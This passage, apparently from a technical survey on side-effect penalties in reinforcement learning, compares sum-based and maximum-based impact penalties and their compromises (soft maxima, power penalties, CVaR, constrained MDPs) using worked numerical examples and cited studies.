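|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Ten deviations of 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Ten deviations of 2 | 22 | 2 |
| One deviation of 3 | 5 | 3 |

Under the maximum, every further deviation of size 2 or less adds no penalty. If each one raises the agent's task reward by 0.4, the agent does best to cause all ten, whether they are of size 0.5 or size 2. Under the sum, it would cause none of them, because even a deviation of size 0.5 adds more to the penalty than to the task reward.

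Larger harms can become worthwhile to the agent if it can repeat them. A single deviation of 3 raises the maximum by 1 and saves only 0.4, so the agent avoids it. But if all ten chances are of size 3, the agent can take them all for the same increase of 1 and save 4. A given λ therefore restrains the agent less in longer episodes, which offer more chances. To prevent the agent from taking them all, a designer would need a λ above 4 for ten chances and above 40 for a hundred.

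As with plan B in the storeroom, the agent has a reason to keep the change at each step small. It can cut its penalty to a tenth by spreading the same change evenly over ten times as many steps.

A penalty on levels prevents this, but the agent can still cause harm, repair it and cause it again with no added penalty. If it borrows a hundred chairs from an office one at a time, returning each before it takes the next, its maximum is the same as if it had borrowed one. The maximum also doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps a chair.

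Because the maximum never falls, the agent can't lower it by undoing an effect. This removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, but also any reason to pick up a chair that the agent has knocked over. The agent still has a reason to prevent a harm that would set a new maximum. With the inaction baseline, it would therefore close the front door before the wind could break the vase, unless it had already done something worse.

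A single accident or faulty measurement can have a lasting effect too. If a sensor wrongly registers a deviation of 5 at the third step, the agent can cause real deviations of up to 5 for the rest of the episode without further penalty.

### Where only the worst moment matters

The maximum is the right rule when harm begins at a threshold and exceeding it once is fatal. Lake ice that bears 100 kilograms may hold for a hundred crossings with a load of 90, but it would break under a load of 110. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for safety in general, because one large violation can be catastrophic however small the episode's total penalty is. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to pass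 through narrow spaces. One gap that is too tight makes the whole route useless, however wide the others are.

Even here, the maximum is an imperfect fit, because a penalty proportional to the largest load discourages the agent from carrying 90 kilograms instead of 50, although the ice is equally safe under both. The designer can avoid this by penalizing only the excess over 100 kilograms, if they know that threshold.

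Penalizing only the worst moment is wrong for harms that add up. If a factory releases a gram of mercury into a lake every day for a thousand days, the largest release is one gram, but the lake ends up with a kilogram. The designer can sometimes solve this by measuring the level, such as the total mercury in the lake, instead of the daily change. That works only if the harm accumulates in something measurable. If a delivery robot wakes a different household every night, nothing measurable builds up from one night to the next, so the maximum for a year is one disturbed household.

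### Why the usual recursion fails

Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. If V(s) is the expected discounted total of penalties from state s onwards, c is the penalty at the current step and s′ is the next state, then

V(s) = c + γ · E[V(s′)]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance could do. The agent can use this equation without knowing how it reached s, because penalties already paid don't affect its best choice.

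For a maximum, the obvious replacement (without discounting) is V(s) = max(c, E[V(s′)]). This is correct in a predictable environment. *Planning with General Objective Functions* gives an efficient planning method for such environments that covers a large class of objectives in which the order of the rewards makes no difference, as it makes none to a maximum. With chance involved, the replacement fails, because the expected maximum can be larger than the maximum of the expectations. For a fixed number c and a random number X, Jensen's inequality gives

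E[max(c, X)] ≥ max(c, E[X])

A choice between two actions shows why this matters. An agent has one step left. It can gamble, causing a deviation of 10 or 0 with equal probability, or it can play safe and cause a deviation of 7. Let M be the running maximum, the largest deviation so far. The expected maximum for the episode is then:

| Running maximum M | Gamble | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 |
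| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent should gamble if M is below 4 and play safe if M is between 4 and 10. If M is 10 or more, the choice makes no difference. Earlier damage reduces the benefit of a lucky outcome. For example, if M is 6, the maximum stays at 6 even when the gamble succeeds.

An agent that sees only the current state can't make this distinction, because the state is the same in every row. The faulty recursion also gets the third row wrong. It assigns the gamble a value of max(6, 5) = 6 and the safe option a value of max(6, 7) = 7, so the agent gambles, although the gamble's true expected maximum is 8.

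When an agent maximizes its highest reward, the past has the opposite effect. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which an agent first receives a reward of 6. It then chooses between one action that gives 12 or 0 and another that gives 9 or 7, each with equal probability. The riskier action has an expected maximum of 9, against 8 for the other, because the agent's maximum stays at 6 even if the action gives 0. Without the initial 6, the expected maximum would be 6 for the riskier action and still 8 for the other.

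*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* measures the loss in a case where the goal is to maximize the lowest reward, which is equivalent to minimizing the highest cost. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. It should gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1. An agent that remembers the first reward gets an expected lowest reward of −0.15. A method without this memory always takes the 0 and gets −0.5.

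Penalizing the maximum also makes λ less reliable. When costs are summed, some λ gives the same best value as a fixed limit on the expected total, under mild conditions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that this can fail when the limit applies to the peak cost, even in an environment with two states, so tuning λ may never lead to the best policy that respects the limit. They define the peak with a recursion that takes the larger of the current cost and the expected future value, which matches the true peak only in predictable environments.

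### Adding the running maximum to the state

The repair is to make M part of the state, so that the agent can take it into account, and to charge only for increases in it. Let c_t be the cost at step t, which for an impact penalty is the deviation d_t. The running maximum starts at M_0 = 0 and follows the rule

M_{t+1} = max(M_t, c_t)

At each step the agent pays

max(c_t − M_t, 0)

If the cost sets a new record, the agent pays the difference between the new record and the old one. Otherwise it pays nothing. For costs of 2, 1, 5, 3 and 6, the charges are:

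| Step | Cost | M before the step | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The charges add up to 6, the largest cost. This always works for non-negative costs, because each charge equals M_{t+1} − M_t, which makes the total a telescoping sum:

(M_1 − M_0) + (M_2 − M_1) + … + (M_T − M_{T−1}) = M_T − M_0 = M_T

The problem is now an ordinary one with a sum of charges, so the Bellman equation holds again. When M is 6, the gamble has an expected charge of ½ × 4 = 2 and the safe option has a charge of 1, so the agent chooses the safe option. When M is 0, the expected charge is 5 for the gamble and 7 for the safe option, so the agent gambles.

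*Tackling Decision Processes* proves that the expected sum of charges equals the expected value of the original objective for every policy, in both random and predictable environments. A designer can therefore use an existing learning algorithm unchanged and keep its guarantees. The same construction works for the minimum, the mean and several other functions, though each needs different information recorded in the state. Some safety algorithms also use this construction, such as the one Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*.

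Zhang and colleagues instead apply the whole penalty, M, once, when the agent reaches its goal. The total is the same, but penalizing each increase as it happens usually makes learning easier, as with other telescoping penalties.

If penalties can take 50 different values, the larger state makes a table of states up to 50 times as long. Tang and colleagues derive learning rules for the discounted maximum and many other aggregates without enlarging the state. That saves memory, but an agent whose policy depends only on the original state must act the same way in every row of the gambling table.

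An ordinary agent no longer needs its reward signal once it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose state includes past rewards has to keep receiving them. Similarly, a robot with the running maximum M in its state has to measure its deviations for as long as it is in use. This is another drawback, because designers often train robots with extra sensors, or in a simulator that reveals hidden variables, and these may be missing where the robot works.

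Vamplew and Foale suggest a learned model that predicts the missing rewards, but they show that it can mislead the agent. In their example, an agent collects two kinds of reward and wants the smaller of the two totals to be as large as possible. Its first action gives 4 of one kind or 4 of the other, at random, and its second action gives 4 of whichever kind the agent chooses. An agent that sees the first reward always ends with 4 of each. The model predicts the average first reward, 2 of each kind, which never occurs. An agent that relies on this prediction picks the wrong second action half the time, so its smaller total averages 2. It would do better to take a different route that always gives 3 of each.

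They therefore recommend training the agent with the model's predictions from the start if it will have to rely on them later. A model that predicts average deviations causes the same problem for a running maximum. After a gamble that causes a deviation of either 10 or 0, the model would set M to 5 every time.

### What discounting does to the charges

The charges add up to the maximum only if nothing discounts them. With γ = 0.9, the charges of 2, 3 and 1 in the example above become

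2 + 0.9² × 3 + 0.9⁴ × 1 = 5.09

instead of 6. The incentive to delay returns as well. A single deviation of 6 brings a penalty of 6 at step 0 and 2.09 at step 10.

The order of the deviations now matters too. An agent that causes a deviation of 6 and then one of 2 receives a total penalty of 6. If it causes the smaller one first, the total is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. If it can delay the large deviation until step 10, it does best to cause the small one afterwards, when it adds no penalty. The total is then 2.09, compared with 3.39 if it causes the small one at step 0 and the large one at step 10.

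Discounting the costs before taking the maximum, as in max(c_0, γc_1, γ²c_2, …), causes a different problem, because the amount of harm an agent can do without increasing its penalty grows over time. If an agent causes a deviation of 2 at step 0 and γ is 0.99, a deviation at step 100 doesn't raise the discounted maximum unless it is larger than 2/0.99¹⁰⁰ = 5.46. Veviurko and colleagues use this discounted maximum for rewards, and their agent keeps track of the threshold by dividing its record by γ at every step. The rising threshold gives an agent that maximizes rewards a reason to collect the largest one early, but it gives an agent that minimizes costs a reason to delay the largest one.

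A designer can avoid both problems by discounting the task reward but not the charges, as Zhao and colleagues do. This requires separate estimates of future reward and future charges. In an episode with a fixed end, the designer can also set γ to 1 for both. Dividing each charge by γᵗ would restore the identity within an ordinary discounted return, but it would make late charges very large. With γ = 0.99, a charge at step 500 would be multiplied by about 152. Such large, rare charges would probably make learning unstable.

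### Methods that maximize rewards

Much of the work on learning with a maximum comes from problems where the agent is looking for one very good outcome. In drug design, for example, a program that proposes a series of molecules needs only one that works. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to this goal. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Ordinarily it moves this estimate towards the current reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Gottipati and colleagues move it towards the larger of the two:

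max(r, γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

They prove that repeated updates converge to a single solution. However, Veviurko and colleagues show that in random environments this solution is only a lower bound on the expected maximum, because of Jensen's inequality, and that following it can lead to the wrong policy.

Gottipati and colleagues tested the method on a small, predictable grid of gold mines, where an agent has 11 steps to collect gold. The bottom row offers the highest total, 27.5, but no mine there is worth more than 6. The top row offers a total of 26.8 and includes a mine worth 9. In ten training runs each, ordinary Q-learning always settled on the bottom row and the new method always chose the top row. They also report significantly better results than existing methods at generating molecules.

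The middle row of the grid contains penalties of −8. During training, the agent often crossed it to reach the mine worth 9, because a negative reward doesn't change the highest reward. An impact penalty would have the same problem if a designer subtracted each deviation from the task reward and then maximized the highest result. Side effects would hardly be penalized, since the agent would need only one good moment. The maximum has to apply to the deviations alone, while the task rewards still add up. Taking the maximum of the negated deviations doesn't work either, because it selects the step with the least harm.

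Methods that maximize the lowest reward are easier to convert, since −d is lowest at the step with the most harm. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, developed one for communication networks, where the slowest link limits the speed of the whole route. They replace the addition in the Bellman update with another operation, such as the minimum, and prove that the updates converge if this operation never magnifies differences between estimated values. They also state that in random environments the result may not be the true expected objective, so the agent's policy may not be optimal. Their method performed well on two network problems and on versions of two standard tests, balancing a pole on a cart and the video game Breakout.

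Veviurko and colleagues solved the problem that randomness causes for maximum rewards by adding the record to the state. They proved that their version of the Bellman update converges to the true expected maximum, and that the usual methods for training neural-network policies still apply. They also compared it with ordinary learning in mazes where a ball has to reach a goal. In one series of tests, the agent received rewards only in every k-th cell on the way, with k from 1 to 4. The new method worked at every spacing, while ordinary learning tended to get stuck at an intermediate reward when the cells were far apart.

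Veviurko and colleagues also made the maze random by sometimes replacing the agent's action with an arbitrary one. Their method still solved it, but the 2020 update gave very inconsistent results. In two simulated tasks where a robot arm must push or slide a puck to a target, their method learned to reach the target, while the ordinary method failed completely.

Part of their explanation for this success is that an agent has no reason to stay at a mediocre reward it has already recorded, because leaving can't lower its maximum. With penalties, the same property gives an agent no reason to avoid further harm up to the worst level it has already reached.

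### Methods that penalize costs

*Tackling Decision Processes* includes a test that is closer to an impact penalty. An agent has to land a simulated spacecraft in a random wind and receives the usual rewards for landing safely and using little fuel. High speed could overheat the craft, so the designers subtract a multiple of its highest speed, which gives the objective the form of a task reward minus λ times a maximum over time. They compared this penalty with one on the sum of squared speeds, training five agents at each penalty weight. The agents with the maximum penalty consistently achieved a better trade-off between task reward and highest speed.

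That is good evidence that the charges work in practice, including under random conditions. It is weaker evidence about which penalty is better in general, because the comparison uses the quantity that one of the two penalties targets. A comparison based on total frictional heating might have favoured the sum.

The paper reports that on other tasks, where the agent searches for the best solution it can find in one run, learning was slow at first when runs lasted many hundreds of steps. It suggests this is because an untrained agent rarely improves on its record and so receives almost no signal. An untrained agent with a maximum penalty could have the same problem, since it may cause its worst deviation early and get no further feedback about harm in that run. The paper suggests starting with short runs and gradually lengthening them.

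Zhang and colleagues use only costs. Their agent has to reach a goal in a random environment, and the designer ranks its objectives in strict order, for example minimizing the maximum cost first and then the sum. They prove that planning with the running maximum in the state converges when costs have an upper limit.

They also found that free harm can stop the agent from reaching its goal at all. Suppose every cell in a grid has a cost of 20, except for a gateway with a cost of 30 that leads to the goal. After its first step, the agent can walk in circles forever without increasing its maximum, while going through the gateway would raise it to 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the agent a fixed number of steps and add a very large cost if it hasn't arrived by then. The agent has to know how many steps remain, so the state must include that number too. With an impact penalty, the task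 reward can serve the same purpose if it is larger than λ times the increase in the maximum.

Their first experiment uses a grid of this kind with two gateways, one with a cost of 30 and one with a cost of 90. Interior moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time. The agent had 200 steps and a cost of 1,000,000 for failing, and it went through the 30-cost gateway. This confirms that the planning method works, but a sum might well have led to the same choice. Because the gateways differ by 60, the 90-cost gateway would have the lower total only if it saved more than three ordinary steps. In the path Zhang and colleagues print, the agent slipped back several times and was in the 30-cost gateway five times. Under the maximum, only the first visit added to its cost.

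In the second experiment, the agent also had to visit certain places in order and avoid a forbidden cell. When plans had the same maximum penalty, it chose the one with the lowest sum of penalties. It again went through the gateway with the lower penalty. This tie-break gives the agent a reason to avoid harm below the running maximum. Suppose an agent has already caused a deviation of 2 and can finish its task with or without causing ten more of the same size. The maximum is 2 either way, but the sum is lower without the extra deviations, so the agent avoids them.

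Under a strict order, the sum has no influence when the maxima differ, so an agent chooses a hundred deviations of 2 over a single deviation of 2.01. Zhang and colleagues allow a small tolerance ε and treat an action as equally good if its expected maximum is within ε of the best. With ε at 0.02, the agent would choose the single deviation of 2.01, but it would still choose the hundred deviations of 2 over one of 2.03.

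## Compromises between the maximum and the sum

The sum doesn't depend on how a total is divided between steps, and the maximum depends only on the largest deviation. Several rules fall between the two, giving large deviations more than proportional weight while still counting small ones. Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of their maximum but don't describe any.

### Raising deviations to a power

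The simplest rule raises each deviation to a power p before adding. If the agent splits a total deviation D equally over n steps, each part is D/n and the penalty is

n · (D/n)^p = D^p · n^(1−p)

With p above 1, the penalty falls as n grows, so the agent does best to spread its effects out. With p below 1 the penalty rises, and the agent does best to cause everything at once. With p = 1, n drops out. The four storeroom plans, with a penalty on changes, show all three cases:

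| Plan | Square roots (p = 1/2) | Plain sum (p = 1) | Squares (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six cups at the first step | 2.45 | 6 | 36 |
| B: one cup at every step | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: six cups at the last step | 2.45 | 6 | 36 |
| D: two cups, twice | 2.83 | 4 | 8 |

With squares (p = 2), the robot chooses plan B, as it does under the maximum, although plan D breaks two fewer cups, the fewest of any plan. Plan D has the lowest penalty only if the power p is between about 0.63 and 1.58.

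Unlike the maximum, a power penalty increases with every additional deviation. After one deviation of 2, ten more of the same size add 40 to the sum of squares. But a power penalty barely counts very small deviations. A thousand deviations of 0.01 add 10 to the plain sum and only 0.1 to the sum of squares.

Whether that is a fault depends on how the harm grows. Road engineers have a rule of thumb that wear increases with roughly the fourth power of the load on an axle, so one axle carrying 10 tonnes does as much damage as sixteen carrying 5 tonnes each, and p = 4 is about right for that harm. A power below 1 fits a harm that comes mostly from starting at all. For example, when a road has to be closed for repairs, one long closure may be better than ten short ones.

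The power penalty is still a sum over steps, so the ordinary Bellman equation holds and the agent needs no memory of earlier harm.

Heitzig and Potham use a related rule across time. They measure people's power at each moment, P, in bits and add up 2^(−ηP) over future moments, with discounting, so the moments when people have least power weigh most. With η = 1 and no discounting, two moments at 1 bit each give 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. One moment at 2 bits and one at 0 give 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, which is worse. They raise the total to the exponent ρ before averaging over possible outcomes, so a designer can set the aversion to bad moments and the aversion to bad outcomes separately. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives two reasons for discouraging trades between present and later power. Such trades seem undesirable in themselves, and an agent that maximizes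 an imperfect measure without restraint may ruin whatever the measure leaves out.

### Soft maxima

A soft maximum approximates the largest deviation but also responds to the others. The most common one, log-sum-exp, is

(1/β) · ln(e^(βx_1) + … + e^(βx_n))

where β > 0 sets the sharpness. The sum inside the logarithm contains the term for the largest deviation, and none of the n terms is bigger than that one. The result therefore lies between the maximum and the maximum plus ln(n)/β, and it approaches the maximum as β grows.

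With β = 1, plans A and C score 6.01, B scores 2.79 and D scores 2.93, so the robot narrowly prefers B. It prefers D if β is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Repeated harm adds only a little to the penalty. In an eleven-step episode, the soft maximum is 2.86 if one step has a deviation of 2 and the rest have none, and 4.40 if every step has a deviation of 2.

The formula has an awkward feature, which is that an episode without any deviations scores ln(n)/β instead of zero. If episodes vary in length, the agent pays for harmless steps. Subtracting 1 from each exponential removes this:

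(1/β) · ln(1 + Σ_t (e^(βx_t) − 1))

This version is zero when nothing happens. It always lies between the maximum and the sum, and it approaches the sum as β goes to zero.

Another version averages the values with weights that grow exponentially with their size. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines it for agents with several objectives:

Σ_i x_i·e^(αx_i) / Σ_i e^(αx_i)

An exponentially weighted average can lower an agent's penalty when the agent causes an additional side effect. With α = 1, deviations of 5 and 0 score 4.97, while deviations of 5 and 1 score 4.93. The score falls because the second deviation gains weight but is still small enough to pull the average down. Log-sum-exp doesn't have this problem, since it rises whenever any deviation does.

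Experimenters have tried an exponential rule in four small gridworlds, applying it across objectives instead of across time. The agent had one score for its task and one for impact. The rule turned each score v into ln(v + 1) if it was positive and 1 − e^(−v) otherwise, then added the two. A total impact of D, scored as −D, gave a penalty of e^D − 1. The experimenters judged the agents by a separate measure that subtracted points for lasting harm, such as a broken bottle or a door left open. The table gives the average of this measure after 5,000 training episodes, over 100 repetitions.

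| Gridworld | Plain sum | Exponential rule | Plain sum, impact scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.42 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| Doors | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Pushing a box | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.62 |

The experiment provides little evidence about which shape is better, because the original weight on impact was probably too low. The exponential rule is clearly ahead in the first two columns, but the plain sum did just as well, and far better in the box task, once the impact scores counted a hundred times as much. The exponential rule also reached 40 in the box task when the impact scores were ten times larger.

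### Penalties that start at a threshold

A designer can also ignore deviations up to some size θ and penalize only the excess, max(x_t − θ, 0), at each step. With θ = 1, plans A and C score 5, D scores 2 and B scores 0. The robot can then break one cup at every step forever without penalty. Ignoring small deviations is acceptable for loads on lake ice that never come near the breaking point, but not for cups.

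If the threshold applies to the total instead, the free zone becomes an allowance that the agent can use up only once. With an allowance of 4 cups, D scores 0 and the other three plans score 2 each. The drawback is that the agent has to remember how much of the allowance is left.

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, study the mirror image of this rule for rewards. A total reward of x scores

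x − λ · max(t − x, 0)

so falling short of t brings an extra penalty. Their program makes a copy of each state for every running total up to t, and at each step it adds the change in the score. This is the same device as charging for increases in a running maximum. They tested it on models of a protocol by which computers elect a leader. The largest had about 18 million states, which a threshold of 13 expanded to 240 million, and finding the best policy took about 40 minutes. The time grew roughly in proportion to the threshold.

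### Bad moments and bad outcomes

Tang and colleagues list another kind of objective from earlier work that counts only the k largest values. For deviations, k = 1 gives the maximum and k = n gives the sum. A similar approach applied to whole episodes instead of steps gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of an agent whose total cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but the mean of its worst 10% is 100. The worst fifth (α = 0.2) averages 50 and the worst half (α = 0.5) averages 20. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. This agent satisfies any limit on expected cost above 10 because, as *SteinGate* (2026) points out, many safe runs can balance a few catastrophes.

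CVaR is closely related to the threshold penalty. For a total cost C, it equals

min over η of η + (1/α) · E[max(C − η, 0)]

With η fixed, the second term is a threshold penalty on the total. The minimization then sets the threshold according to the agent's own behaviour, at the total that only a fraction α of episodes exceed. Replacing max(·, 0)/α with other functions gives a family of risk measures. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) notes that this family includes entropic risk. Entropic risk is log-sum-exp with an average over outcomes in place of the sum.

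Another way to generalize CVaR is to sort the outcomes by penalty and give the worse ones more weight. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats CVaR as the case where outcomes in the tail have equal weight and all others have zero weight. A designer who wants to avoid the jump in weight between the two groups could let the weights rise gradually.

A large total deviation over an episode is easy to confuse with a large deviation at a single step. For example, suppose two agents act in episodes of 100 steps. Agent X causes one deviation of 10 in every episode. Agent Y causes no deviation in nine episodes out of ten, and a deviation of 1 at every step of the tenth.

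| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of each episode's largest deviation | 10 | 0.1 |
| Mean total in the worst 10% of episodes | 10 | 100 |
| Mean deviation in the worst 1% of all steps | 10 | 1 |

X and Y have the same mean total, but Y looks better under the maximum over time and X looks better under CVaR of the total. The last row uses a method from *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025). The method applies the risk measure to single-step rewards, pooled over time and chance, so it picks out bad moments wherever they occur. For a fixed threshold, this gives an ordinary reward at each step, which a standard learning algorithm can handle while an outer loop adjusts the threshold.

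Penalizing the spread of outcomes instead can backfire. Baier and colleagues examine agents that maximize their expected reward minus λ times its variance. Once such an agent has collected a lot of reward, it does best to collect as little more as possible, because further gains add more to the variance penalty than to the mean. Penalizing only outcomes below the mean can lead to the same behaviour. Baier and colleagues prove that replacing the variance with the mean absolute deviation, which grows in proportion to distance from the mean, prevents this behaviour if λ is at most 1/2, but not always if λ is larger.

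An impact penalty with a variance term has the same defect in reverse, because it can fall when the agent does more harm. Suppose an agent's total deviation is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so with a weight of 0.2 on the variance the penalty is 10. If the agent deliberately causes a deviation of 5 in the episodes that would have had none, the mean rises to 7.5 but the variance falls to 6.25, and the penalty drops to 8.75. CVaR gives no such incentive, since extra harm in a good episode can't lower the average of the worst ones.

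### Trying to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods that limit the mean cost of an episode. In three simulated navigation tasks, a robot had to reach targets or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and the limit was a total cost of 25 over at most 1,000 steps. The worst 10% of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In one task, one method had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

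Stricter rules didn't solve this. In 38 further training runs on two of the tasks, Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches, including two that used CVaR. As the pressure on cost increased, the task reward fell to almost nothing while the tail cost stayed far above the limit.

Results were much better in four tasks where a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. A method with a CVaR penalty kept the worst tenth of episodes within the limit in every training run on three of the tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. This is weak evidence for CVaR, because a variant that penalized the mean cost also succeeded in every run on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. They suggest that the tail is controllable when an agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Almost every episode was safe and earned a high reward in two of the running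 tasks, compared with only 7% in one navigation task. But at least one method controlled the tail in every running task, and none did in any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the pattern.

A small tail also gives an agent little to learn from, since it uses only the worst few episodes, such as the worst 2%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows in proportion to 1/α. The paper's method instead uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost over all episodes. By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that the cost exceeds its mean by k or more is at most σ²/(σ² + k²), whatever the distribution. To learn the variance step by step, the agent keeps a running total y of the cost. Without discounting, each new cost c increases the squared total by c² + 2yc,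 and the agent records this increase.

They compared this method with two that use CVaR. The target was to keep the cost within the limit in at least 98% of episodes. Each method had 30 training runs in each of three environments. The new method met the target in 100%, 87% and 87% of runs, while the better CVaR method in each environment met it in 3%, 87% and 53%. The extra caution reduced the task reward. In the third environment, where an agent crosses a frozen lake, the new method earned 0.67 and the better CVaR method earned 0.93.

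The new method can also favour deliberate harm in principle, because it depends on the variance. Suppose an agent's penalty for each episode is 0 or 10 with equal probability. The inequality can't guarantee the 2% target for a limit of 30, even though the penalty never exceeds 10. If the agent raises every 0 to 5, the variance falls enough for the guarantee to hold.

### Choosing the extra number

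Each of these compromises adds a number that somebody has to choose. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that the temperature of a soft minimum has to be chosen, but also warns that a plain worst-case rule can make an agent overly conservative.

Units complicate the choice more for some rules than for others. If a designer counts each cup as 2 instead of 1, they have to halve β in the soft maximum, or double a threshold, to rank the plans as before. A power penalty still ranks plans with equal task rewards the same way, but every score is multiplied by 2^p, so λ has to change. The fraction α in CVaR has no units and stays the same. Power penalties also depend on the length of a time step. If a controller takes twice as many steps and causes half as much change at each one, the sum of squares falls by half.

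The plain sum also has the problem of units, because λ has to convert deviations into task reward. Tetteh and Fleming used weights of 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation and 20 to 30 for running, since rewards in the two kinds of task differ so much in scale. Tangri and Calliess consider such tuning too demanding in many real settings and prefer a fixed limit on how often the cost may be too high.

The best reply to the objection is that the sum and the maximum are choices of p too. A designer who adds up deviations has chosen p = 1, which treats one deviation of 2 as exactly as bad as two deviations of 1. If one deviation of 2 is as bad as m deviations of 1, the matching power is p = log₂ m. For m = 3, p is about 1.58, and plans B and D tie because each of D's two accidents counts as much as three single cups. People who know what is in the storeroom can estimate m more easily than they can pick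 p directly.

Heitzig and Potham narrow the choice by starting from conditions that a measure of human power should satisfy. They prove, for example, that the exponent on a person's chance of reaching each goal must be above 1 for reliable options to count for more, and they argue for 2. The conditions rule out many formulas and parameter values, but the designer must still decide how averse the agent should be to inequality and risk.

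## Constraints: a budget for the whole episode or a limit at every step

With a penalty, the designer decides how much extra reward justifies a given amount of harm, and the agent causes harm whenever the reward is large enough. A constraint instead limits the harm directly, and the agent collects as much reward as it can within that limit. The limit can apply to the total over an episode or to each step, so the designer still has to choose between something like a sum and something like a maximum.

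The usual framework for a limit on the total is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step has a cost c_t ≥ 0 as well as a reward r_t, and the agent looks for the policy with

the largest E[Σ_t γᵗr_t] such that E[Σ_t γᵗc_t] ≤ B

Here B is the budget, and the cost can again be the deviation d_t.

### From a budget to a penalty weight

The most common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that the algorithm adjusts during training. It turns the problem into

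max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[Σ_t γᵗr_t] − λ · (E[Σ_t γᵗc_t] − B)

For any given λ, the term λB is a constant, so the agent maximizes the familiar r_t − λc_t. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes, the program trains the agent on this reward and updates λ in parallel. If C is the average cost of recent episodes and η is a step size, a typical update is

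λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − B))

With B = 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Position* that a fixed λ is the special case η = 0. Overman and Bayati use a similar update for a penalty that sums several evaluators' concerns. Their update keeps the long-run average loss at or below a chosen target.

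In the storeroom with unequal rewards, plan A earns 10 and breaks six cups, plan D earns 7 and breaks four, and standing idle earns nothing and breaks none. With a fixed weight λ on the sum of changes, the designer had to find a value between 1.5 and 1.75 to get plan D. With an undiscounted budget of four cups, D is the best policy, and the algorithm rather than the designer has to find that range by adjusting λ.

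A budget of three cups is harder to meet exactly. If λ is above 1.75, the robot stands idle, and if λ is slightly lower, it breaks four cups. The best policy is to follow plan D with probability 3/4 and otherwise stand idle, which on average breaks three cups and earns 5.25. Because choosing at random between plans can produce averages that lie between their results, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value, a property called a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* gives this as the reason the method finds the best policy in the limit of unlimited data.

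Random choices don't help if the robot must never break more than three cups in an episode. Suppose there is also a plan E, which breaks three cups and earns 4.5. It is the best plan within the limit, but no fixed λ makes it score highest, because standing idle is better if λ is above 1.5 and plan D is better if λ is below 2.5.

Ramirez and colleagues describe the same gap in the training of neural networks. Their simplest example minimizes cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. With a fixed weight below 1 on sin x, the weighted sum is smallest at π/2, which breaks the limit. With a weight above 1, it is smallest at 0, where cos x is at its maximum. Using an adjustable multiplier, they found the right x at every limit they tried, provided they damped the multiplier's movements enough.

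Ramirez and colleagues also object that tuning the weight λ takes too much work. In one case, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that left a network with about half its parameters, whereas a constrained method can do this in one. They also argue that limits make a system more accountable. Anyone can check a system against a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision, but lowering λ can look like routine tuning. They make this case only for requirements that are not negotiable, and many side effects are negotiable, since a large enough benefit could justify breaking a vase.

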